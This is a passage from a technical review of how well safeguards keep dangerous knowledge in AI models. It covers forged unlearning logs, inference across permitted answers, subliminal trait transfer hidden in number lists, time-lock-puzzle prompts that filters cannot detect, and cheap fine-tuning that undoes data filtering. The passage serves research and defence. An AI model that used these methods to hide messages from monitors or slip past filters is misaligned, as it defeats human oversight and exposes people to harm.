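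A training log does not prove that a record was unlearned either. It lists the weights at every step and the batch of records used for each update, so that a checker can repeat the calculation. An owner who wants to avoid retraining can keep the weights and change the listed batches, replacing each one that contains the deleted record with a batch that omits it and has nearly the same average gradient. Such a batch is easier to find when batches are large, because averages over many records vary less.

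Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the weights after a forged step differed from the real ones by only about 0.000001. They forged a sample of individual steps and acknowledge that other checking methods might catch the forgeries. They conclude that an owner can only offer evidence of having run a suitable algorithm, and suggest verifiable computation, which lets an outsider confirm that a program ran correctly on given data. The hospital could then prove that its new model came from the old dataset minus one dialogue. The proof would not rule out a second copy of that dialogue in the dataset under another name.

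A regulator could also test the deletion procedure with canaries, as in an audit of DP. Suppose the regulator submits 100 artificial dialogues before training, each with a random number, and keeps a second random number for each that it never submits. After asking the hospital to delete all 100 dialogues, the regulator counts the pairs in which the model assigns the submitted number a higher probability. For a model trained without the dialogues, the count would be about 50, and it would reach 70 or more in only about 1 in 25,000 tests. A claim of ε = 1 for the whole request, with a negligible δ, would limit that probability to at most e times as much, or about 1 in 9,000. A count of 70 would therefore be strong evidence against the claim, but a count near 50 would be much weaker evidence for it, because the hospital might have suppressed the planted numbers without deleting them.

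## Can a model that knows something dangerous be kept from revealing it?

A developer who can't remove dangerous knowledge from a model can still try to control what the model tells people. Checking each answer separately does not limit how much someone can infer from many permitted answers. Refusing at random does limit this, but it turns away honest users as often as malicious ones. Filters can also miss information that a text carries without stating it, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter can find such information in the output of some models.

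### Permitted answers that add up

Suppose a model knows which of four options correctly answers a dangerous question, and a reader considers all four equally likely, so learning the correct one would give the reader 2 bits of information. A filter blocks any response that names the correct option, A. It permits one response that implies the correct option is A or B, and another that implies it is A or C. A reader who sees both can work out that it is A.

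In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of attacker. A "security adversary" wants the model to produce a forbidden text, so a filter can look for that text. An "inferential adversary" wants information and does not care which texts reveal it. Glukhov and colleagues compare today's filters to early attempts to anonymise data by removing names, which failed because combinations of the remaining details still identified people.

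They measure an inferential adversary's success by the change in belief in the dangerous answer. If that belief rises from p to p′, the **impermissible information leakage** is

p′ log₂(p′/p) bits.

A rise from 10% to 90% leaks 2.85 bits, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, also ninefold, leaks 0.03 bits. If several answers are dangerous, the total leakage is the sum over those answers. Mutual information would also include growing confidence in harmless answers, which the developer has no reason to prevent.

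A defence is a "(k, ε)-information censorship mechanism" if the expected leakage over k replies is at most ε. This must hold for any k questions and for every prior belief in a set the developer chooses.

Glukhov and colleagues also bound the total leakage from several replies. If each reply alone leaks at most ε, then k replies leak at most kε, plus a correction that they take to be zero when the true answer determines every reply. The four-option question is a counterexample. Each hint alone raises the reader's belief in the correct option from 25% to 50%, leaking 0.5 bits, so the rule limits the leakage from both to 1 bit. Together they raise it to 100%, leaking 2 bits. The proof treats the replies as if they were drawn from the reader's own beliefs, in which case confidence in option A would not change on average, but they come from a model that knows the answer.

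The rule does hold for mutual information, which averages over all the answers the reader considers possible. By that measure, each hint carries 1 bit and the two together carry 2. The calculations below therefore use mutual information.

### Refusing at random

Glukhov and colleagues propose a defence that gives the model's real answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise. They set t to ε divided by the largest leakage any single answer could cause. No answer to the four-option question can reveal more than 2 bits, so t = ε/2. They also prove that, if an empty reply is useless, the service keeps only a fraction t of its usefulness.

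The table shows what happens when someone asks for the correct option directly and the service decides independently each time whether to answer.

| Requests answered | Leakage per request, in bits | Chance of a correct guess after 1 request | Chance after 10 requests | Leakage after 10 requests, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 62.5% | 99.9% | 2.00 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 32.5% | 73.8% | 1.30 |
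| 1% | 0.02 | 25.8% | 32.2% | 0.19 |

An honest user can ask again, but so can an attacker. To keep the total leakage from 1,000 requests below 0.2 bits, the service could answer only one request in 10,000. It could instead refuse only questions on dangerous subjects, but it would then have to recognise every question whose answer might help an attacker.

A cleverer defence can't avoid the trade-off entirely. Let Z be the answer to the dangerous question and U the answer an honest user wants. Glukhov and colleagues proved that with any defence that keeps the leakage of a reply below ε, the user learns at most

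ε + H(U|Z) + the information the reply gives about harmless answers to the dangerous question.

If a toxicologist and a poisoner want to know the same thing, H(U|Z) is zero, and the toxicologist can learn little about the dangerous answers. The bound allows an almost fully useful reply if the toxicologist's question is unrelated to the poisoner's.

The random defence also depends on a refusal itself revealing nothing, which is often untrue of ordinary filters. If a service truthfully rules out each wrong option but refuses to comment on the correct one, its refusal reveals all 2 bits. Random refusals avoid this because the decision to refuse does not depend on the answer.

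### A preference hidden in numbers

Even a filter that recognised every dangerous statement would miss information that no statement expresses. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original design:

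1. The researchers give a model, the teacher, a hidden instruction that says it loves a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, until 10,000 examples remain.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student, which is a fresh copy of the same model, on these examples without the hidden instruction.
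5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before this training and in 50.4% afterwards.

The numbers can easily carry such a message. A list of ten three-digit numbers can carry about 100 bits, so 10,000 lists can carry about a million, and picking one animal out of a thousand takes only 10. By the data processing inequality, anything the student learned about the teacher's instruction must have been in the filtered data.

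### Why a shared starting point helps

As Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Through Noise*, Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and a student start from the same weights, one small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or, at worst, perpendicular to that direction.

A simplified version is short. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the starting weights by a small change Δ_T, and let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes a gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T. Hence

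Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

This holds whatever the inputs are about, but both models must have the same J. With different starting weights, the guarantee disappears.

The theorem does not directly cover a teacher that has only received an instruction, because its weights have not changed. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the teacher's internal activations. Training on the teacher's data gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector while the teacher generated data, the trait hardly transferred. A preference for an animal also did not transfer if that animal's vector did not change the original model's stated preference.

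Brockers and colleagues showed that the teacher and student do not need to share all their starting weights. They trained a small teacher network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a student on random noise to match teacher outputs that had nothing to do with digits. The student learned to recognise digits without seeing any, even when its hidden layers started from different random weights from the teacher's. However, its output layers had to be compatible with the teacher's. When the researchers replaced the student's digit-recognising output layer with a random one, its accuracy fell to chance.

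*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer between language models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture, though it was usually much weaker than transfer between copies of the same model. When teacher and student were built from the same small Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's favourite animal than every control student, and the median gain in the probability of naming that animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% of students beat every control, and the median gain was 0.8 points. Same-model pairs had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's token probabilities instead of the numbers it generated.

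### How fragile is the effect?

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an unstable side effect of LoRA, the adapter method described earlier. The wolf preference was strongest in adapters of intermediate size and absent when the team trained all the weights. It also depended on the general instructions at the start of a conversation. The student that named the wolf in 50.4% of answers did so in only 12.9% without the instructions it had seen in training.

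Some of this fragility came from the training settings. In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, Feng (2026) adjusted the learning rate for each adapter size and used up to a million examples. Models then acquired the trait at every adapter size, and also when all their weights were trained. Blank and colleagues had reported that plain gradient descent does not transfer traits, but Tang and colleagues transferred them with it by using a much higher learning rate. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

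Tests based only on the student's answers can also miss a trait. In one of Feng's runs, the student almost never named the cat during the first thousand training steps, although the probability it gave to "cat" was rising steadily. The usual sampling method discards unlikely words, so the preference did not show in its answers until it was fairly strong.

A test can also measure the wrong trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teacher models preferences for certain colours, cities, animals and other things, then measured how much the log-probability of each option rose in the student. In 678 of 900 cases, some other option gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald.

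### Information that is present but hard to read

Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could learn, which can be far more than real readers learn. In a typical public-key encryption system, for example, the encrypted text and the public key together determine the message, so such a reader could recover it by trying every possibility. A reader with ordinary computers and no private key learns nothing useful. Decryption makes the information about the message usable without adding to it.

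Subliminal data lie in between. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues could not identify the trait by asking language models to examine the numbers. When Hadley and Gultepe added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another, which suggests that the signal depends largely on accidental connections inside the model. The link between emerald and green shows that these connections preserve some meaning.

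Much of the signal can also be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn with the same frequencies. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) shows that in theory the data are enough to identify the teacher's instruction. For a candidate instruction s, the model's expected error in predicting the numbers in the data is a constant plus the KL divergence between its predictions under the true instruction and under s. If different instructions lead to different predictions, this divergence is zero only for the true instruction. Anyone who has the model can therefore check a guess easily, but finding the right guess means searching a vast number of possible texts.

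Their method, SALVE, first learns a list of numbers that works like an instruction. It then prompts the model to put that list into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while none of seven common search methods ever did. It also recovered traits from datasets that the student had failed to learn from.

Other methods examine the student's weights. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, take several datasets from one teacher, each for a different task, and train a copy of the same model on each. The trait should change the weights in nearly the same way every time, while the skills needed for each task vary. If Δ̄ is the average change and S describes how the changes vary between tasks, the estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

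S⁻¹Δ̄.

This favours directions in which the change is consistent. A direction's inconsistency is the variance of the change along it divided by the square of the average change. Egan and colleagues proved that if the trait's inconsistency is at most a tenth of any shared skill's, at most about 1% of the estimate's squared length lies outside the trait's direction. The proof assumes that the trait's strength is unrelated to the skills each task uses.

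In their tests, removing this direction from the weights eliminated the animal preference without harming performance on the tasks they measured. Amplifying it made the model mention the animal even when asked unrelated questions, so an investigator could discover the trait without knowing what to look for. However, the tests used only one 7-billion-parameter model, small adapters, and the same hidden instruction for every task. The method also always returns a direction, even if there is no trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) likewise identifies traits from a student's weight changes without access to the training data.

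These experiments mostly concern simple preferences, and they do not show that a list of numbers could teach a student a detailed dangerous procedure.

### What an efficient filter cannot see

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that filters have limits that better design cannot remove. Their main theorem concerns filters that examine prompts before they reach a model. For any varied source of innocent prompts, someone could build a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

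The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. A standard version starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. With r = 2, n = 35 and t = 10, the answer is 16. Someone who knows that 35 = 5 × 7 can find this answer with only four squarings. With large primes, the creator may need a few thousand multiplications, while everyone else needs a billion squarings, one after another.

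The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that solving a puzzle unlocks it. The encrypted request and the puzzle both look like random digits, so the attacker uses them in place of random numbers to choose the words of an innocent-looking prompt. The model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, and follows the request. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

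Faster filters do not always help. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model has a public key and the matching private key, no filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for efficient computation, can detect the harmful prompts. These versions of the theorem rely on weaker or more conventional cryptographic assumptions than the main one, but someone has to build the model to cooperate with the attacker.

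Another theorem covers filters that read the model's answers. For every model, there is a modified one whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. An idealised judge, which can solve puzzles that no efficient computer can, decides which outputs are harmful. The result therefore applies to harms that nobody could foresee from the text, such as hidden consequences of a complicated plan, and has little bearing on plainly written dangerous instructions.

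Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models behave in contrived ways. The theorems show that such models can exist, so no filtering method can work for every model, but they don't show that an ordinary chatbot hides requests like this. The theorems also assume that the filter can't examine the model's weights or internal computations. In the main construction, the model has to decrypt the harmful request before following it, so a monitor with internal access could in principle catch the request then. A filter with as much computing time as the model could also solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues object that a developer who trusted such a filter might as well use it in place of the model.

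These theorems do not affect limits on how much information leaves the model, because such limits do not depend on recognising harmful text. A random refusal, for example, blocks hidden messages as well as visible ones.

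## Does removing dangerous data from training guarantee ignorance?

Removing dangerous text guarantees ignorance of a fact only if the remaining training data are independent of that fact. This can be true of a randomly generated access code but not of a conclusion that follows from ordinary science, which filtering protects only as long as the model fails to work it out. In experiments, filtering has greatly reduced what models know about a topic but has seldom removed everything, and anyone who has the removed text can train the model on it.

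### The independence argument

Developers who filter training data hope they won't need the output filters and refusals described in the previous section. EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* gives the example of a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb. Such a model is unlikely to help a bomb-maker even if it never refuses a request.

Let K be a secret and S′ the filtered training set. If the two are independent, the data processing inequality gives

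I(K;Y) ≤ I(K;W) ≤ I(K;S′) = 0.

No prompt, inspection of the weights or amount of reasoning can then give anyone a better chance of guessing K than they had without the model. The argument does not require noise and holds for models of any size.

Independence has to hold for the dataset as a whole, though, and filters usually check one document at a time. Two documents can each reveal nothing about a secret but reveal it completely together, like the two answers in the earlier coin-toss example.

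A filter can also reveal a secret through what it removes. A large corpus contains every four-digit number many times. If the filter deletes every document that contains the PIN of the hospital's drug cabinet, the PIN is the only four-digit number missing from what remains. The developer could avoid this by deleting all the hospital's security records, whatever digits they contain. Text written by another model is also a risk if that model has learned the secret, since the experiments on subliminal learning show that such text can carry information no reader would notice.

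### A random code and a textbook answer

Suppose the developer wants to hide a random 40-bit cabinet code and the time a certain drug takes to fall to 10 milligrams per litre of blood. The time stands in for a dangerous conclusion. Someone who knows nothing about the drug considers every whole number of hours from 1 to 32 equally likely, which is 5 bits of uncertainty.

The filter removes every document that states the code or the waiting time. Other documents still give the concentration a standard dose produces, 80 milligrams per litre, and its half-life, six hours. The concentration falls to 10 after three half-lives, so the waiting time is 18 hours. The filtered data therefore contain 0 bits about the code and all 5 bits about the waiting time.

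To also hide the waiting time, the filter would have to remove the half-life, which doctors need. Even that might fail, because a model could calculate the half-life from a patient's chart with readings of 80 at noon and 20 at midnight.

H(Z|S′), the entropy of a conclusion Z given the filtered data S′, is the uncertainty about Z that no amount of reasoning can remove. It is 40 bits for the code and zero for the waiting time. A real model might still get the waiting time wrong, but only because it reasons badly, and no theorem in this field establishes how long its reasoning will stay that poor.

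Many real facts lie in between. If theory can't predict which of 16 catalysts works best, a model trained without the experimental results still lacks the 4 bits needed to identify it. Someone with a laboratory can find it by testing all 16.

### What Deep Ignorance found

The most thorough public test on language models is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the study behind EleutherAI's post. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological threats. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test of facts that are related to such threats but harmless in themselves.

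Their filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from relevant scientific papers. The "strong" version deletes every document that contains two or more of them. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The "weak" version is the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it sends flagged documents to a classifier, which removed only 4.96% of that phase's documents. Even when they used the classifier throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

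Multiple-choice tests can overstate knowledge. On the original WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model never sees the options together. The option it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length, counts as its answer. The table shows percentages of correct answers.

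| Training data | Threat-related, options shown | Threat-related, options hidden | MMLU (57 school and university subjects) | Average of MMLU and three other general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 56.05 |
| Strong filter | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 55.53 |
| Weak filter | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 57.88 |

The filtered models did about as well as chance when the answer options were hidden, but still scored 9 or 10 points above chance when the options were shown. They may have used hints that the screening missed or worked out some answers from ordinary biology. The scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

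O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on papers about it. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, while attackers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics. The Wikipedia test is more informative about ignorance because any knowledge that returns after training on unrelated text must already have been in the weights, as it was in the models that regained "unlearned" facts.

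Filtering did not stop the models from using information in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. The independence argument doesn't cover this case because the abstract reaches the output through the prompt, not through the training data. Models with circuit breaking resisted this attack, but no model resisted fine-tuning combined with abstracts in the prompt.

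Adding documents with deliberately false biology to the training data gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtering out toxic text does not reliably make a model harder to misuse. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness.

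### Results from laboratories and later studies

Anthropic's published result is more modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on questions about such topics fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction relative to the 25% chance level, so two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing remained. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

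The researchers' classifier had an F1 score of 0.94 on artificial test documents. A larger model scored 0.96, but when they used it as a second check on flagged documents, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial ones. A filter's measured accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to what it misses in practice.

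Developers also use "filtering" to mean different things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for specific harms to future training runs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for filters that developers can share.

Deleting single tokens can be more effective than deleting whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving biology. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. After document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. The effect of both methods grew with model size.

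*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering by adding, after every 50 ordinary training steps, one step that makes the model worse at predicting the removed medical documents. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. Even the larger amount is only a few hundred long papers.

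Gaining this extra resistance means giving up the independence argument, because the weights depend on a secret once the developer trains against it. If training made a model give a cabinet's true PIN an unusually low probability, an observer could find the PIN by looking for the least likely number. Glarou and Jaggi suppressed a broad subject, where such an attack is much less obvious, but the guarantee of zero leakage no longer holds.

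*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that keeps dangerous sentences in the training data and puts a special token in front of each one. The model still has the knowledge but can learn what to refuse, so protection depends on its behaviour rather than its ignorance.

### Facts that no document states

A model can learn a fact that isn't stated in any of its training documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein and colleagues, tested this by fine-tuning models on evidence scattered across documents. In one task, the training data contained only distances between known cities and an unnamed one. Afterwards the model could identify the unnamed city as Paris without writing out any reasoning.

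One distance places the city on a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third determines which is correct. No single record names the city or comes close to identifying it, so a filter that checks records one by one has no basis for removing any of them.

Across five such tasks, models could state the hidden fact and combine it with other knowledge. Training on the examples sometimes worked even when putting them in a prompt did not. The ability was unreliable, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that later work found models can also describe a behaviour they were trained to show, even though the training data never described it.

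These results probably understate what current models could infer, because GPT-4 is several generations old and newer models can reason at length before they answer. The results also don't show how far such inference goes in practice, since the hidden facts were simple and the training data contained a lot of evidence for each.

### What better reasoning changes

Suppose a dangerous procedure contains 60 bits of detail that an outsider would have to get right. Textbook science determines 50 of them, and the other 10 are known only from experiments whose results the filter has removed. A model that cannot reason from the textbooks must guess all 60 bits and has practically no chance of succeeding. If it could reason perfectly, it would have to guess only 10 bits, which leaves 1,024 equally likely possibilities. Better reasoning can never reduce the uncertainty below 10 bits, but someone who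 can test the possibilities needs at most 1,024 attempts.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained some models on protein sequences that included viral proteins and others on sequences with those proteins filtered out. They then tested how well the models ranked the effects of mutations. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered models' correlation scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196. The filtered models' scores rose by 0.071, or 36% as much, although they had seen no proteins labelled as viral. On other proteins, filtering made almost no difference to the improvement.

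Larger models thus recovered part of the missing ability from related proteins, while the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened. Filtering therefore "gets better with scale" if the developer wants a filtered model to lag behind an unfiltered one, but not if the model must stay below a fixed level of danger, because the filtered models kept improving. The 36% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%.

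Maiwald and colleagues restored nearly all the lost ability by fine-tuning on the removed sequences, using at most about $80 of computing time. They estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Both figures apply only if the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think the data may be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

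Search tools weaken filtering much as reasoning does, because they supply premises that the training data lacked. Rathi and Radford still expect filtering to remain useful. A model that has to work out a dangerous answer step by step gives a monitor more text to examine, provided it reasons in writing. Kyle O'Brien, who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, is more pessimistic and writes that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but won't hold up as models improve.

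Even the best possible reasoner can only guess a random 40-bit code that is independent of its training data. Filtering is therefore most reliable for passwords, private records and experimental results that theory can't predict, and least reliable for conclusions that a good student could reach from the remaining textbooks.

### What a 1% miss rate leaves behind

The independence argument also requires a perfect filter to give zero. If a filter misses 1% of a million dangerous documents, 10,000 remain. If it misses each document independently, a fact in 10 documents has about a 10% chance of surviving in at least one, and a fact in 100 has about a 63% chance.

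In a test on labelled documents, the term list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98.2% of the relevant ones, so it would miss about 18,000 in every million. Catching that many also meant deleting a lot of harmless text. The strong filter deleted about 35 million of the 410 million documents in the main training phase. If a million of those 410 million were dangerous, about 34 of every 35 deleted documents were harmless.

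The model's capacity is too large to prevent it from storing 10,000 documents. At 500 tokens per document and 2 bits per token, they contain 10 million bits. A model with 6.9 billion parameters that stores 2 bits in each can hold 13.8 billion bits, more than a thousand times as much.

How often the surviving documents repeat each fact matters more. The table assumes that each of the million documents states one dangerous fact and that all the facts are equally common.

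| Number of different facts | Documents per fact before filtering | Documents per fact after a 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 |

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) added invented facts to the training data of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000, in line with what Allen-Zhu and Li found for made-up biographies. By that standard, a 1% miss rate would let such a model learn all of the dangerous material in the first row, some of it in the second, and little of it in the last two.

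Larger models seem to need fewer exposures to learn a fact. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) compared three models and found that the two with 6 and 7 billion parameters formed clear internal representations of facts after far less exposure than the one with 1 billion. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models learned some facts that appeared only one to ten times and forgot some that appeared more than a thousand times. No fixed number of exposures is therefore safe. How quickly a model learns a fact also depends on what else it has to learn. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), small models learned almost nothing about particular people for a long period, which grew longer with more people in the data.

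A real filter's misses are not independent. A filter built from technical terms will tend to miss plain-language explanations, so if a fact usually appears in plain language, most documents containing it survive. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some French because a few of the documents its developers had selected as English contained French phrases. Rathi and Radford also randomly flipped some of their own filter's labels and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Removing more text compensated for a poor classifier, but it also weakened the model's other abilities.

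*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) proposes a method that tolerates dangerous documents the labels miss. It reserves a small part of the network for the dangerous subject. Documents labelled dangerous change only that part, which the developer sets to zero after training. Unlabelled dangerous documents also tend to change mainly the reserved part, because it already handles the subject.

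They tested this by removing Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, the remaining network learned only as much Spanish as it would have from ordinary training on 965,000 tokens. In a separate test on Wikipedia, the method required about 5% more computation. The largest model had only 254 million parameters. Even with perfect labels, the method cannot guarantee zero leakage. The reserved part is active while the model trains on unlabelled documents, so what it has learned from dangerous text can influence the weights that remain.
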